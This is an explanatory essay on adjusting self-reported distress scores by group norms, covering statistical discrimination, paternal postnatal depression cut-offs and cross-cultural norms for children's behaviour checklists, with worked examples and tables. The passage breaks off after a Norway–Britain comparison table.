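# Adjusting distress reports by demographic group norms, and the risk of stereotyping

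## What it means to adjust a distress report by a group norm

A distress report is anything a person says about their own suffering, from a tick on a depression questionnaire to a message to a chatbot. Clinicians and survey researchers depend on these reports because nobody can observe suffering directly. But people report differently, so two people who feel equally bad may score 8 and 14 on the same form. A person's reporting tendency is the usual difference between the distress they report and the distress they feel. A group also has a reporting tendency if its members, on average, report more or less distress than they feel.

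If a clinician believes that a demographic group, such as men or the people of one country, underreports distress, an obvious remedy is group adjustment, which means treating every member's distress as somewhat worse than reported. This usually relies on a group norm, which is either the group's typical score or a cut-off based on it. A cut-off is the score at or above which a clinic refers a person or a researcher counts them as a case. The alternative is individual calibration, which corrects a report using information about the person who made it, such as their past reports.

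Group adjustment is controversial because it uses a generalisation about a group to change the interpretation of what one person said. This can make estimates more accurate on average, but it is also close to what most people mean by stereotyping.

### Why anyone would correct a report

The best-known argument for distrusting the reports of badly-off people comes from the economist Amartya Sen. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) discusses women in poor households and the claim that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, will answer with her family's welfare or find the question unintelligible. Sen thought it a serious mistake to conclude that she has no welfare of her own. Deprived people may know of no alternative to their situation, or accept it as legitimate, and limiting their desires to what seems feasible spares them disappointment. Philosophers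 call a want or judgement that has shrunk in this way an adaptive preference. A researcher who measures welfare by happiness or satisfied desire will then hardly detect the deprivation.

Sen later applied the argument to health statistics in a short *British Medical Journal* article, *Health* (2002). Kerala had the highest life expectancy of any Indian state, about 74 years, and by far the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, where lives were short and medical services poor, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported more illness than Keralans for each disease compared. Taken at face value, these reports would make Bihar the healthiest of the three. Sen argued that people with schooling and access to doctors are better able to recognise an illness, while people who grow up surrounded by untreated disease may think its symptoms are normal.

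Sen's argument does not by itself justify adding points to poor people's distress scores. He exempted sensations, because someone who feels no pain has no pain, whatever an observer thinks. Much of distress is like pain in this respect. If adaptation has lowered the feeling itself, a low distress report is accurate, and adding points to it introduces an error. The person is still deprived, but the evidence for that is their food and medical care, not a corrected mood score. The case for correction is better where people feel distress but score it low, perhaps because they hide it, or because they are asked whether something is a problem and regard it as ordinary life.

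Deprived people also don't always report less illness. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested Sen's thesis that the deprived underreport, using national surveys from India from 1995 to 2004. People with no education reported more illness and poorer health than the most educated on all four measures. This result doesn't support adjusting the reports of less educated people upward, although the comparison between Kerala and Bihar seems to.

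Reports can be too low overall even when their gradient across groups runs in the right direction. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their own hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the reports substantially understated both. Most of the difficulties with group adjustment arise because distress has no equally good test to check each person's report against.

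### A model of one report

A simple model splits a report into four parts:

report = true distress + group tendency + personal tendency + noise

The group tendency is the average difference between report and feeling in the person's group. The personal tendency is how far the person's own habit differs from that average, so it averages zero across the group. Noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as a misread question. For example, suppose someone's true distress is 14 and their group underreports by 2 points on average. If this person is a point more forthcoming than the average member and happens to tick one box too low today, the report is 14 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 12.

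Among other things, the model leaves out differences in how much of a scale people use. One person's scores might run from 2 to 25 and another's from 9 to 14 over the same range of feeling. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct for that.

Group adjustment comes in three forms. For all three, suppose the average report is 8 in the person's group and 10 in the general population.

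A clinician can adjust a report by adding points, for example by adding 2 to turn a 12 into a 14. This assumes that a point represents the same amount of distress everywhere on the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested that assumption for wellbeing scales in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* and found that people depart only mildly from equal steps. They treated whether one person's 6 means the same as another's as a separate question, and that question matters more here.

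A clinician can leave the score alone and lower the cut-off for one group, referring its members at 10 where others need 12. For a yes-or-no decision, this is identical to adding 2 points to their scores, though it looks less like tampering because the number on the form doesn't change. People often defend a separate cut-off because the shared one misses more real cases in one group, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since it can happen without any underreporting. Suppose a questionnaire works the same way in two groups, but one group has more distress. A shared cut-off will detect a larger share of the real cases in that group, because more of them score well above it.

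**A percentile within the group** shows the clinician how a person ranks among their own group. If reports in both populations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.7 points, a report of 12 is at about the 62nd percentile of the general population and the 72nd percentile of the group. The 72nd percentile of the general population is a score of 14, so ranking within the group in effect adds 2 points, but the clinician never has to state or defend that number. Ranking within the group removes the whole difference between the group averages, whatever caused it, which is right only if the groups suffer equally. If a group reports more distress because its members have more, the percentiles hide the excess.

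### Statistical discrimination

In the 1970s, economists worked out the arithmetic of judging individual job applicants by group averages. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, began with a traveller in a strange town who never eats at the hotel. The hotel is sometimes the better choice, but the rule is rational if hotel restaurants are worse at least half the time and finding out about each restaurant costs too much. Similarly, an employer with no dislike of any group can use race or sex in place of information about each applicant, if the employer believes that one group is less qualified on average and good information is expensive. Kenneth Arrow developed the theory independently in "The Theory of Discrimination" (1973, in Ashenfelter and Rees, *Discrimination in Labor Markets*). In his version, employers' beliefs can help create the difference between groups,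 because workers who expect employers to doubt them have less reason to acquire skills.

Statistical discrimination, in this sense, means treating a person differently because of a statistical generalisation, which may be true, about a group they belong to. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) saw no basis for reading the theory as being about employers' mistakes, since competition should drive out employers who keep misjudging a group.

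Aigner and Cain also gave the rule in its most convenient form. With distress in place of skill, it reads:

estimate = (1 − reliability) × group mean + reliability × report

Reliability is the share of the variation in reports that comes from real differences in distress:

reliability = variance of true distress ÷ (variance of true distress + variance of error)

If true distress in the group has a standard deviation of 6 points and the errors in reports have a standard deviation of 3, reliability is 36 ÷ (36 + 9), or 0.8. The best guess of a person's true distress is the report itself when reliability is 1 and the group's average when it is 0. At values in between, the best guess lies between the two, because an unusually high report is more likely than not to contain some upward error.

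A person's tendency to overstate or understate distress counts as error here, but test makers often measure reliability in a way that misses it, by giving people the same questionnaire twice. Someone who habitually understates will do so both times, so the two scores agree and the effect of the habit is mistaken for true distress. In the example just given, if the errors came entirely from stable habits, the retest would show perfect agreement, but the correct reliability to use in the formula would still be 0.8.

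The rule gives different average estimates to equally distressed people from groups with different means, a property that recurs in most disputes about group adjustment. If two people each have a true distress of 12, but one is from a group with a true mean of 10 and the other from a group with a true mean of 8, the first gets an average estimate of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6 and the second gets 11.2. The second person is rated lower only because their group's mean is lower. Within each group, though, the estimates are accurate on average, so the people with an estimate of 11.2 have an average true distress of 11.2. Statisticians call this calibration within groups.

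Aigner and Cain saw the same thing in wages and denied that it was economic discrimination, because each group's average pay still matched its average productivity. They pointed out that, on Phelps's assumptions, paying workers with equal test scores equally would underpay the group with the higher average. Phelps had called it discrimination and wrote, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." The disagreement is partly about definitions, and whether such a rule wrongs anyone is a moral question that needs separate arguments.

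Groups can fare differently under the formula even when their averages are equal. Suppose both groups have a mean of 10, but a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 in one and 0.5 in the other, perhaps because of a poor translation. A report of 16 then yields an estimate of 14.8 in the first group and 13 in the second. The formula also raises low reports toward the mean, so the group averages stay equal. But a clinic that treats only people with an estimate of 14 or more will treat people in the first group who report at least 15, and people in the second only if they report at least 18. Aigner and Cain described the same effect in hiring, where a threshold excludes members of the group that the test measures less reliably, even though no employer is biased and the groups are equally able.

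### One gap, two opposite corrections

The group discussed earlier has an average report of 8, compared with 10 in the general population. One of its members reports 12, and reliability is 0.8. A clinician who ignored the group would estimate 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6.

Suppose the group truly suffers less, so that its true mean is 8. Knowing the group then lowers the estimate to 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.2.

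If the group instead suffers as much as everyone else but underreports by 2 points, adding back the missing points turns the report into 14. Most practical group adjustments stop there. Aigner and Cain dealt with a constant bias of this kind in a footnote, by restoring the missing amount and then applying the formula as before. The true group mean is now 10, so the full calculation is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.2, and knowing the group raises the estimate.

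| What explains the gap of 2 points | Report after correction | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinician ignores the group | 12 | 11.6 |
| The group suffers less | 12 | 11.2 |
| The group underreports | 14 | 13.2 |

The last two estimates differ by exactly 2 points, the size of the gap, at any reliability, so a better questionnaire would not bring them closer. If the gap is partly underreporting and partly a real difference in distress, the estimate falls between 11.2 and 13.2, and it reaches 11.6 when underreporting accounts for a fifth of the gap. Group membership should lower this person's estimate if underreporting accounts for a smaller share than that, and raise it if the share is larger. Knowing the two group averages exactly is therefore not enough to determine which way to adjust.

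A group's average of 8 is equally compatible with less suffering and with more reticence, even if it comes from a million members. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, call this "the fundamental identification problem of scale use". People differ both in their states and in how they turn a state into a number, and we cannot separate the two from the number alone. Separating them requires evidence from outside the reports, such as a question whose right answer is the same for everybody, or a physical measurement. Research on knee X-rays, for instance, has traced part of a gap in reported pain to differences in people's joints.

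Aigner and Cain could call a constant test bias "inconsequential" because an employer eventually sees how well people work. The employer can then learn the size of the bias by comparing test scores with later performance in each group. A clinician who adds 2 points to a distress score usually cannot observe the patient's true distress later, so may never find out if the adjustment was wrong.

### What two extra points do to individuals

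Suppose someone has solved that problem, and the group does underreport by 2 points on average. Individual tendencies vary around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. We can ignore noise because it adds the same amount to the squared error before and after the adjustment.

The error in an unadjusted report has two parts, the group's average understatement of 2 points and the person's own departure from that average. The mean squared error (the average squared distance between report and truth) is therefore 2² + 3² = 13. Adding 2 points to everyone's report removes the first part and cuts the mean squared error to 9, a reduction of about 31 per cent. A researcher who only wants the group's average has no reason not to make this adjustment.

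For individual members the results vary a great deal:

| The person's own habit | Error before | Error after adding 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports 5 too low | −5 | −3 |
| Reports 2 too low | −2 | 0 |
| Reports 1 too low | −1 | +1 |
| Reports accurately | 0 | +2 |
| Reports 2 too high | +2 | +4 |

For a person who underreports by exactly 1 point, the adjusted estimate is as far off as the original. For everyone who underreports by less than that, reports accurately or overreports, the adjustment makes the estimate worse. These members' personal tendencies lie more than 1 point, or a third of a standard deviation, above the group's average. In a bell curve they make up about 37 per cent of the group, and they can't be identified from group membership alone. About 25 per cent of the group overreport, and the adjustment moves their estimates 2 points further from the truth.

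Both figures depend on how much personal tendencies vary. If their standard deviation were 1, adding 2 points would worsen the estimate for only 16 per cent of members. If it were 6, the adjustment would worsen the estimate for 43 per cent, so it would be only slightly more likely to help than to harm any one person's estimate. The mean squared error would still fall by 4.

The improvement also depends on the size of the adjustment. Adding points lowers the mean squared error only if the addition is less than twice the amount the group underreports on average. Adding 2 points for a group that underreports by 0.8, for example, makes the estimates worse on average. If the group does not underreport, adding 2 points raises the mean squared error from 9 to 13. The same happens when a clinician mistakenly assigns people from a group that does not underreport to one that does.

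The arithmetic is the same when a clinician subtracts 2 points because they believe that a group exaggerates. Even if the belief is true on average, about 37 per cent of members get a worse estimate, one that makes their distress look at least a point milder than it is. An unnecessary follow-up call usually does less harm than a refusal of treatment, so equal error rates do not make the two adjustments equally acceptable.

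The 9 points of squared error that remain after the adjustment come from differences between members of the same group. If true distress has a standard deviation of 6, applying the reliability formula to the adjusted reports reduces this error to 7.2. To reduce it much further, the clinician has to learn something about the person.

The assumption that reporting habits vary this much within a group is not extreme. Benjamin and colleagues estimated how far each of 3,358 American online workers tended to score above or below others, using questions with the same right answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. This tendency had a standard deviation of about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and all the demographic variables they measured together explained 7 per cent of its variance. In the worked example, group membership would explain 10 per cent of the variance if the underreporting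 group were half of a population and the other half had no tendency on average. Their sample was not representative and covered only one country, and gaps between countries or languages may well be larger.

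## Lower depression cut-offs for fathers than for mothers

Clinics and researchers who screen new parents for depression sometimes adjust for sex. Most use the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire of ten items about the past week, eight on depressive symptoms and two on anxiety. Each item is scored from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 30. The scale was designed for mothers in 1987 and largely leaves out bodily symptoms such as weight loss, which are normal after a birth. A parent who reaches the cut-off should get a clinical assessment, because the score is not a diagnosis.

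Many users set a lower cut-off for fathers than for mothers, which in effect adds points to every father's score. *Parents of young infants report poor mental health and more insensitive parenting* (van den Heuvel, Vacaru and colleagues, 2022), a study from the first Dutch Covid-19 lockdown, counted mothers as at risk of depression from a score of 10 and fathers from 9, on the grounds that men may be less emotionally expressive and so would score lower than equally distressed women. *Factors influencing postpartum depression among Japanese parents* (Yamakawa, Maruta and colleagues, 2023) used 9 for mothers and 8 for fathers, for much the same reason. *Screening fathers for postpartum depression in a maternal-child health clinic* (Wainwright, Caskey and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chicago clinic that used 10 and 8.

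The scores in these studies give the explanation little support. The Dutch fathers averaged 4.4 and the mothers 6.7, which could mean that the men held back or that they were less distressed. The same parents also filled in an anxiety questionnaire. Van den Heuvel and colleagues scored it with one cut-off for both sexes, which 38 per cent of fathers and 40 per cent of mothers reached. In Japan, fathers had higher average scores than mothers at all four surveys, including 4.2 against 3.2 at the first, a few days after the birth. Yamakawa and colleagues still lowered the fathers' cut-off, and reported depressive symptoms in 14.0 per cent of fathers and 6.5 per cent of mothers at that survey. Some of that difference probably comes from the lower cut-off for fathers.

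### The evidence for a lower cut-off

The practice goes back to *Validation of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale for men* (Matthey, Barnett and colleagues, 2001), which compared the scores of 208 fathers and 230 mothers six weeks after a birth with a standardised diagnostic interview. The cut-off that best identified parents with depression or an anxiety disorder was 6 for fathers and 8 for mothers. Fathers endorsed seven of the ten items less often than mothers did, with the largest difference on crying.

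The cut-off of 6 is based on very few men. *Assessing the Mental Health of Fathers, Other Co-parents, and Partners* (Darwin, Domoney and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 12 fathers in the study had any of the disorders, and only 7 had depression. For depression alone, the best cut-off for fathers was 10.

Other studies that compared fathers' scores with interviews reached different conclusions. The table combines the case counts from Darwin and colleagues with accuracy figures from Kennedy and Munyan (2022), *Sensitivity and reliability of screening measures for paternal postpartum depression*, and the British study, Edmondson, Psychogiou and colleagues (2010), *Depression in fathers in the postnatal period*. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder who reach the cut-off, and specificity is the share of people without it who score below the cut-off.

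| Country and disorder | Interview | Fathers with the disorder | Best cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with mothers in the same study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, depression | Diagnostic Interview Schedule | 7 of 200 | 10 | 71.4% | 93.8% | – |
| Australia, depression or anxiety | Diagnostic Interview Schedule | 12 of 217 | 6 | – | – | 2 points lower |
| Britain, major depression | Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-IV | 19 of 189 | 11 | 89.5% | 78.2% | 1 point higher |
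| Sweden, major depression | Prime-MD | 8 of 262 | 12 | 100% | 94.9% | About the same |
| Vietnam, depression or anxiety | Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-IV | 41 of 231 | 5 | 68.3% | 77.4% | Lower |

Chance could produce much of this disagreement. In *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 random samples of 200 people each from a database of 13,255 people who had completed the Edinburgh scale. The best cut-off for the full database was 11. They then looked for the best cut-off in each sample, as a researcher running a small study would. The results ranged from 6 to 16, and only 35 per cent of the samples gave 11. A two-point gap between the best cut-offs for 208 fathers and 230 mothers is well within that range.

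Pooled results give the lower male cut-off somewhat better support. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies validating Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* (Shafian, Mohamed and colleagues) combined seven studies with 2,393 participants and found acceptable accuracy for fathers at cut-offs from 7 to 10. For women, *Accuracy of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS) for screening* (Levis, Negeri and colleagues, 2020) found that 11 gave the highest combined sensitivity and specificity. But Levis and colleagues looked only at major depression, while studies of fathers often include milder depression or anxiety. A broader definition lowers the best cut-off even if nobody underreports. In the British study, the best cut-off for the same fathers fell from 11 to 9 when the definition also included generalised anxiety disorder.

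*Towards effective screening for paternal perinatal mental illness* (2024), which covers six earlier reviews, found that the best cut-offs for fathers ranged from 5 to 13, with no consensus. *The Impact of the New Families Home Visiting Program on Depressive Symptoms*, a Norwegian study, reports that validation studies most often recommend a cut-off of 10 for men, which is also the one originally suggested for women. Wang and Wells (2026), in *Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale Factor Structure and Invariance in Fathers*, used 10 for 1,615 Swedish fathers.

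The belief in a lower cut-off for fathers has also spread through misreading. The British study, by Edmondson and colleagues, found a best cut-off of 11 for fathers and 10 for mothers, although this comparison is weak too because only 7 of the mothers had depression. Yet Baldoni, Agostini and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A Psychometric Study of the Perinatal Assessment of Maternal Affectivity (PAMA)* that the British study had confirmed the Australian difference.

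### Underreporting and other reasons for a different cut-off

Even if the best cut-off is lower for fathers, that wouldn't prove that fathers underreport. The best cut-off also depends on how common depression is and on how bad it is to miss a case or raise a false alarm.

Suppose that men and women report symptoms in the same way, and that a score of 11 is three times as common among depressed parents as among others. Edmondson and colleagues cite an estimate that 13 per cent of new mothers have depression, and *Towards effective screening for paternal perinatal mental illness* cites one of about 8 per cent for fathers. The odds of depression before screening are then 13 to 87 for a mother and 8 to 92 for a father. A score of 11 triples these odds, which makes the probability of depression 31 per cent for the mother and 21 per cent for the father. A clinic that follows up everyone with at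 least a 25 per cent chance of depression would contact the mother but not the father. The lower prevalence among fathers is therefore a reason to set their cut-off higher than mothers'.

The harm done by screening errors may support the opposite conclusion. In a Swedish study discussed in the same review, 83 per cent of fathers whose scores suggested depression had not told a health professional about it. Missing a depressed father at screening does more harm if nobody else is likely to notice his depression, so a clinic could reasonably use a lower cut-off for fathers even if they answer every question frankly.

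Most validation studies choose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives a percentage point of either the same weight, whatever the prevalence of depression. The resulting cut-off will be lower for fathers than for mothers if men underreport their symptoms. It will also be lower if fathers without depression are less distressed than mothers without depression, or if depressed fathers tend to have milder illness.

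To show that fathers underreport depression on a questionnaire, researchers need an independent measure of depression. A diagnostic interview is the closest available, but it also depends on what the father is willing to disclose. If he hides his distress from the interviewer too, the researchers record him as not depressed and treat his low score as correct. Edmondson and colleagues interviewed fathers without their partners present, which may have reduced this problem but can't have removed it.

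The Japanese cut-off of 8 has a weaker basis. Nishimura, Fujita and colleagues (2015), in *Paternal postnatal depression in Japan*, reported a sensitivity of 81.8 per cent and a specificity of 94.1 per cent for it, citing their own earlier research. For that earlier study, Kennedy and Munyan list a second self-report questionnaire, the CES-D, but no interview. A reticent man would probably score too low on both questionnaires, so agreement between them can't measure how much men underreport.

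The crying item is better evidence that the Edinburgh scale works differently for men. Only 2.3 per cent of the Australian fathers endorsed the statement "I have been so unhappy that I have been crying". A man who rarely cries can answer truthfully and still score up to 3 points less than an equally unhappy woman who cries often. This would justify changing or dropping that one item. A lower cut-off is a cruder remedy because it makes the same allowance for fathers who do cry and have already reported it.

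### Cases found and false alarms

The British study provides the data to calculate the effect of a lower cut-off. Edmondson and colleagues sent the questionnaire to 4,107 fathers seven weeks after a birth and got 1,562 back. They tried to contact every father who scored 10 or more, but only a quarter of those who scored less, so low scorers were underrepresented among the 192 men they interviewed. In a second analysis, they counted each low scorer four times to correct for this, which gives the equivalent of 540 fathers, 22 with major depression and 518 without. At a cut-off of 11, this weighting lowers sensitivity from 89.5 to 77.3 per cent and raises specificity from 78.2 to 92.9 per cent.

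The same reweighting can be applied to the other cut-offs in their results:

| Cut-off | Depressed fathers found, of 22 | False alarms, of 518 | Share of flagged fathers who are depressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 15 | 26 | 37% |
| 11 | 17 | 37 | 31% |
| 10 | 18 | 54 | 25% |
| 9 | 22 | 74 | 23% |
| 8 | 22 | 110 | 17% |
| 7 | 22 | 158 | 12% |

Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 9, as the Dutch researchers did, identifies 4 more depressed fathers but also adds 20 false alarms. Many clinics would accept five extra follow-up conversations for each extra case. Lowering it from 9 to 8 adds 36 false alarms and identifies no more depressed fathers.

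In these reweighted numbers, sensitivity and specificity add up to more at a cut-off of 9 than at 11, the cut-off that Edmondson and colleagues recommended. But the 4 extra cases at 9 are one man counted four times. If he had declined the interview, every depressed father in the study would have scored at least 10, and lowering the cut-off to 9 would have detected no more cases. The study therefore can't show which of two cut-offs is better when they differ by only one or two points.

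These counts don't justify treating the sexes differently either. Levis and colleagues also suggested lower cut-offs for women if the aim is to avoid missing cases. If a clinic thinks it worth holding five follow-up conversations to find one more depressed father, it needs some further reason not to do the same for mothers.

In Chicago, 7 of 24 fathers screened positive, either by meeting the cut-off of 8 or by reporting any thought of self-harm. Two of the 24 asked for mental health services. Wainwright and colleagues acknowledged that the lower cut-off increased the risk of over-identification.

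### Two fathers who score 9

Suppose two fathers each score 9. One is reticent, and a typical parent who felt as he does would score 12. The other is frank, and his score is accurate. Suppose also that a good clinician would diagnose depression only in the reticent father.

The clinic flags neither man if it uses the Dutch cut-off for mothers (10) or the Swedish cut-off (12), so it misses the reticent one. It flags both if it uses the Dutch cut-off for fathers (9) or the Australian cut-off (6), and the frank one is a false alarm. Because both men score 9, the clinic treats them alike under any cut-off and gets one of them wrong. A reticent mother who feels the same as the reticent father and also scores 9 gets no follow-up under the Dutch rule, because the clinic assumes that women say what they feel.

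Six fathers in the British sample scored exactly 9, of whom one had major depression and five did not.

### Asking about other symptoms

Some researchers think that depressed men may become irritable, drink more or take risks, and that a questionnaire about sadness and crying will miss them however it is scored. The Gotland Male Depression Scale has 13 items and covers symptoms such as aggression and irritability. The newer Perinatal Assessment of Paternal Affectivity has eight items and covers anger, addictions and risky behaviour such as driving too fast.

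So far there is little sign that such questions uncover many hidden cases. In a Danish study cited by Baldoni and colleagues, the Edinburgh scale flagged 5 per cent of fathers and the Gotland scale only 3.4 per cent. The two scales do flag partly different men. *Towards effective screening for paternal perinatal mental illness* reports a kappa of 0.49 between them in a Danish study, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review concluded that neither scale is sufficient alone.

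Swedish researchers therefore merged the two and cut the result to 12 questions. Kennedy and Munyan report that in 438 fathers who answered online, the combined scale was more sensitive than the Edinburgh scale, with a sensitivity of 90.5 per cent and a specificity of 80.5 per cent. The study measured depression with another questionnaire, so these figures have the same weakness as the Japanese ones. *Should we screen new Dads for depression?*, a summary by the National Elf Service, notes that most of the men were well paid and highly educated, so the sample was also unusual.

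New questions could distinguish between the two fathers who score 9. If the reticent one says he has been losing his temper and drinking every night, the clinic can follow him up because of his own answers and leave the frank one alone. The questions won't help with a man who also hides his drinking, and some men drink or lose their temper without being depressed. A combined scale therefore still needs testing against interviews.

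The scale doesn't have to be for men only. Baldoni and colleagues gave a maternal version of the paternal questionnaire to 225 pregnant women and dropped the item on addictions and risky behaviour because responses to it had no clear relation to the other answers. That may reflect a real difference between the sexes, but women also have a reason not to drink or smoke during pregnancy. After the birth, a clinic could ask both parents the same questions about anger and alcohol. This would also help detect depression in mothers who show it as irritability, and it would avoid any legal limits on scoring by sex. The Chicago social workers thought that many fathers accepted help more readily when staff presented it as routine for everyone.

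## Children's problem scores read against the norms of a society

Group adjustment can also apply to whole countries. The Achenbach System of Empirically Based Assessment (ASEBA) is a set of questionnaires on emotional and behavioural problems, and its software can apply different norms to the same score depending on the society a family comes from. Achenbach (2019) describes the method in *International findings with the Achenbach System of Empirically Based Assessment (ASEBA)*. On the main form for ages 6 to 18, the Child Behavior Checklist, a parent rates about 120 problems, such as "Worries" and "Gets in many fights", as 0 (not true of the child), 1 (somewhat or sometimes true) or 2 (very or often true). The ratings add up to a Total Problems score.

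A parent's rating describes someone else, so it is not strictly a distress report. The parent's reporting tendency is therefore the one that matters, and a child may score low because the parent overlooks problems or thinks them normal. Teachers and children aged 11 or older can fill in similar forms.

### How the norm groups are built

To build the norms, Achenbach and his collaborators first calculated the mean Total Problems score in a population sample from each society. They then averaged these means, weighting each society equally regardless of sample size, and called the result the omnicultural mean. Societies whose mean is more than one standard deviation below the omnicultural mean make up Group 1, those more than one standard deviation above it make up Group 3, and the rest are Group 2. The standard deviation is that of the societies' means, which vary much less than individual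 children's scores. The researchers then pooled the children's scores within Group 1 and within Group 3 and calculated norms for the total and for narrower scales such as Anxious/Depressed and Aggressive Behavior. They did the same for Group 2 on some forms, but on others they used the existing American norms because the American average was in the middle of that group.

ASEBA's *Multicultural Comparisons of CBCL/6-18, TRF, and YSR Scores* summarises the data behind the first version, which covered 55,508 children in 31 societies. The societies' mean scores ranged from 13.1 in Japan to 34.7 in Puerto Rico, with an omnicultural mean of 22.5 and a standard deviation of 5.7. The middle band, within one standard deviation of that mean, ran from about 17 to 28 and contained 19 societies. Six fell below it (Japan, China, Sweden, Norway, Germany and Iceland) and six above it (Puerto Rico, Portugal,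 Ethiopia, Greece, Lithuania and Hong Kong).

The rule is coarse. Societies with means of 18 and 27 get the same norms, so the software doesn't adjust for the 9-point difference, but societies with means of 16 and 18 get different norms. A society can also change groups. Portugal was in Group 3 in 2009 but is in Group 2 in ASEBA's February 2023 list. New data on Portuguese children could cause such a move, but so could adding other societies, because that changes the omnicultural mean.

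### One score under three sets of norms

The exact cut-offs depend on the child's age and sex, but published averages are enough for a rough example. Bangirana, Nakasujja and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability of the Luganda version of the Child Behaviour Checklist*, give a mean of 38.2 and a standard deviation of 23.0 for Group 3. The omnicultural mean of 22.5 can represent Group 2 and the Japanese mean of 13.1 Group 1, both with a standard deviation of 17, about the average within a society. Suppose a child counts as a clinical case from 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 per cent of children score that high.

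| Norms | Mean | Standard deviation | Approximate cut-off | A child who scores 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 13.1 | 17 | 39 | A case, 2.2 standard deviations above the mean |
| Group 2 | 22.5 | 17 | 48 | A case, 1.6 above |
| Group 3 | 38.2 | 23 | 73 | Not a case, 0.5 above |

A child who scores between 39 and 47 is a case only under the Group 1 norms. A child who scores between 48 and 72 is a case under the Group 1 and Group 2 norms but not under the Group 3 norms. On these figures, a Portuguese child with a score of 50 became a case when Portugal changed groups, without any change in the parent's answers.

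Bangirana and colleagues had to choose a norm group for 64 Ugandan children who had survived cerebral malaria, because there were no Ugandan norms. They used Group 3, which then consisted of Algeria, Ethiopia, Portugal and Puerto Rico, because they thought these countries were more similar to Uganda than those in the other groups. The children's average score was 57.6, and 9 of the 64 reached the clinical range. Under the approximate Group 2 cut-off of 48, a child with the average score would have counted as a case. They warned that without Ugandan norms they couldn't confidently separate the effects of malaria from those of the children's environment or the translation.

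### What the 10 per cent means for one child

A later analysis of 72,493 children grouped 45 societies into ten culture clusters, such as "Anglo" and "Confucian". Society and culture cluster together explained about 10 per cent of the variation in scores. The earlier figures for 31 societies give much the same answer:

5.7² ÷ (5.7² + 17²) ≈ 0.10

A child's society is therefore a poor guide to the child's score. Knowing it reduces the typical error of a guess by only about 5 per cent, because the square root of 0.9 is 0.95. Achenbach also points out that the ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile overlap for any two societies, even Japan and Puerto Rico. Many Japanese children score higher than many Puerto Rican children.

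But the choice of norms can still matter a great deal for a child with a high score, because a modest difference between two societies' averages can mean a large difference in the proportion of children who score that high. If scores in Japan and Puerto Rico followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 17, a shared cut-off of 48 would flag about 2 per cent of Japanese children and 22 per cent of Puerto Rican children. Real scores bunch at the low end, so these percentages are rough.

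Achenbach attributes the other 90 per cent to differences among individual children, but this part also includes differences between parents in the same society. If one German mother notices every worry and another notices few, their children's scores will differ even if the children are equally anxious, and norms for Germany can't correct for this.

The 10 per cent also doesn't reveal whether parents in high-scoring societies have more troubled children or are simply readier to report trouble.

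### The objection that norms hide hardship

If children in a high-scoring society really do suffer more, perhaps because of poverty or war, their scores raise the society's average and therefore the cut-off. A level of distress that would make a child a case elsewhere then falls in the normal range, and the more widespread the hardship, the more distress is missed. In a low-scoring society where children really are better off, the lower cut-off can lead to mild problems being classified as clinical.

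Achenbach defends the norms by comparing problem scores with height and weight. Societies differ in average height, so norms should reflect this, and a clinician can then see how a child differs from others in the same society. Separate norms do help with that, but the comparison also supports the objection. A centimetre is the same length everywhere, so differences in average height are real. In a population stunted by hunger, a malnourished child may be of average height by local norms, and a doctor who used only those norms would miss the malnutrition. Separate norms are better justified if a point on the questionnaire, unlike a centimetre, does not mean the same thing everywhere.

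Clinicians also don't need separate norms to find the worst-off children within one society, because children of the same age and sex stay in the same order under any set of norms. If a clinic has room for 20 of them and takes those with the highest scores, it will take the same 20 under Group 1 or Group 3 norms. The choice of norms matters when a clinic treats everyone above a cut-off, when a government uses the number of cases to decide how many clinics to fund, or when families from several societies use one clinic.

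### Evidence on reporting and distress

The best test of why scores differ used another questionnaire, the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire. *The Nordic advantage in child mental health* (Heiervang, Goodman and Goodman, 2008) compared 6,658 children aged 8 to 10 in the Norwegian city of Bergen with 4,898 children of the same age in Britain. The average problem score from parents' answers was 5.9 out of 40 in Norway and 8.4 in Britain. The researchers also had detailed psychiatric interviews with the parents of all the British children and 1,024 of the Norwegian ones. Clinicians in both countries made diagnoses from these interviews and a shorter questionnaire for teachers, and the same psychiatrist trained and supervised them all.

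| | Norway | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children with an emotional disorder | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Children with a behavioural disorder | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Average parent score, children with an emotional disorder | 10.5 | 18.1 |
| Average parent score, children with a behavioural disorder | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| Parents who saw a definite or severe problem, emotional disorder | 24% | 46% |
| Parents who saw a definite or severe problem, behavioural disorder | 69% | 57% |

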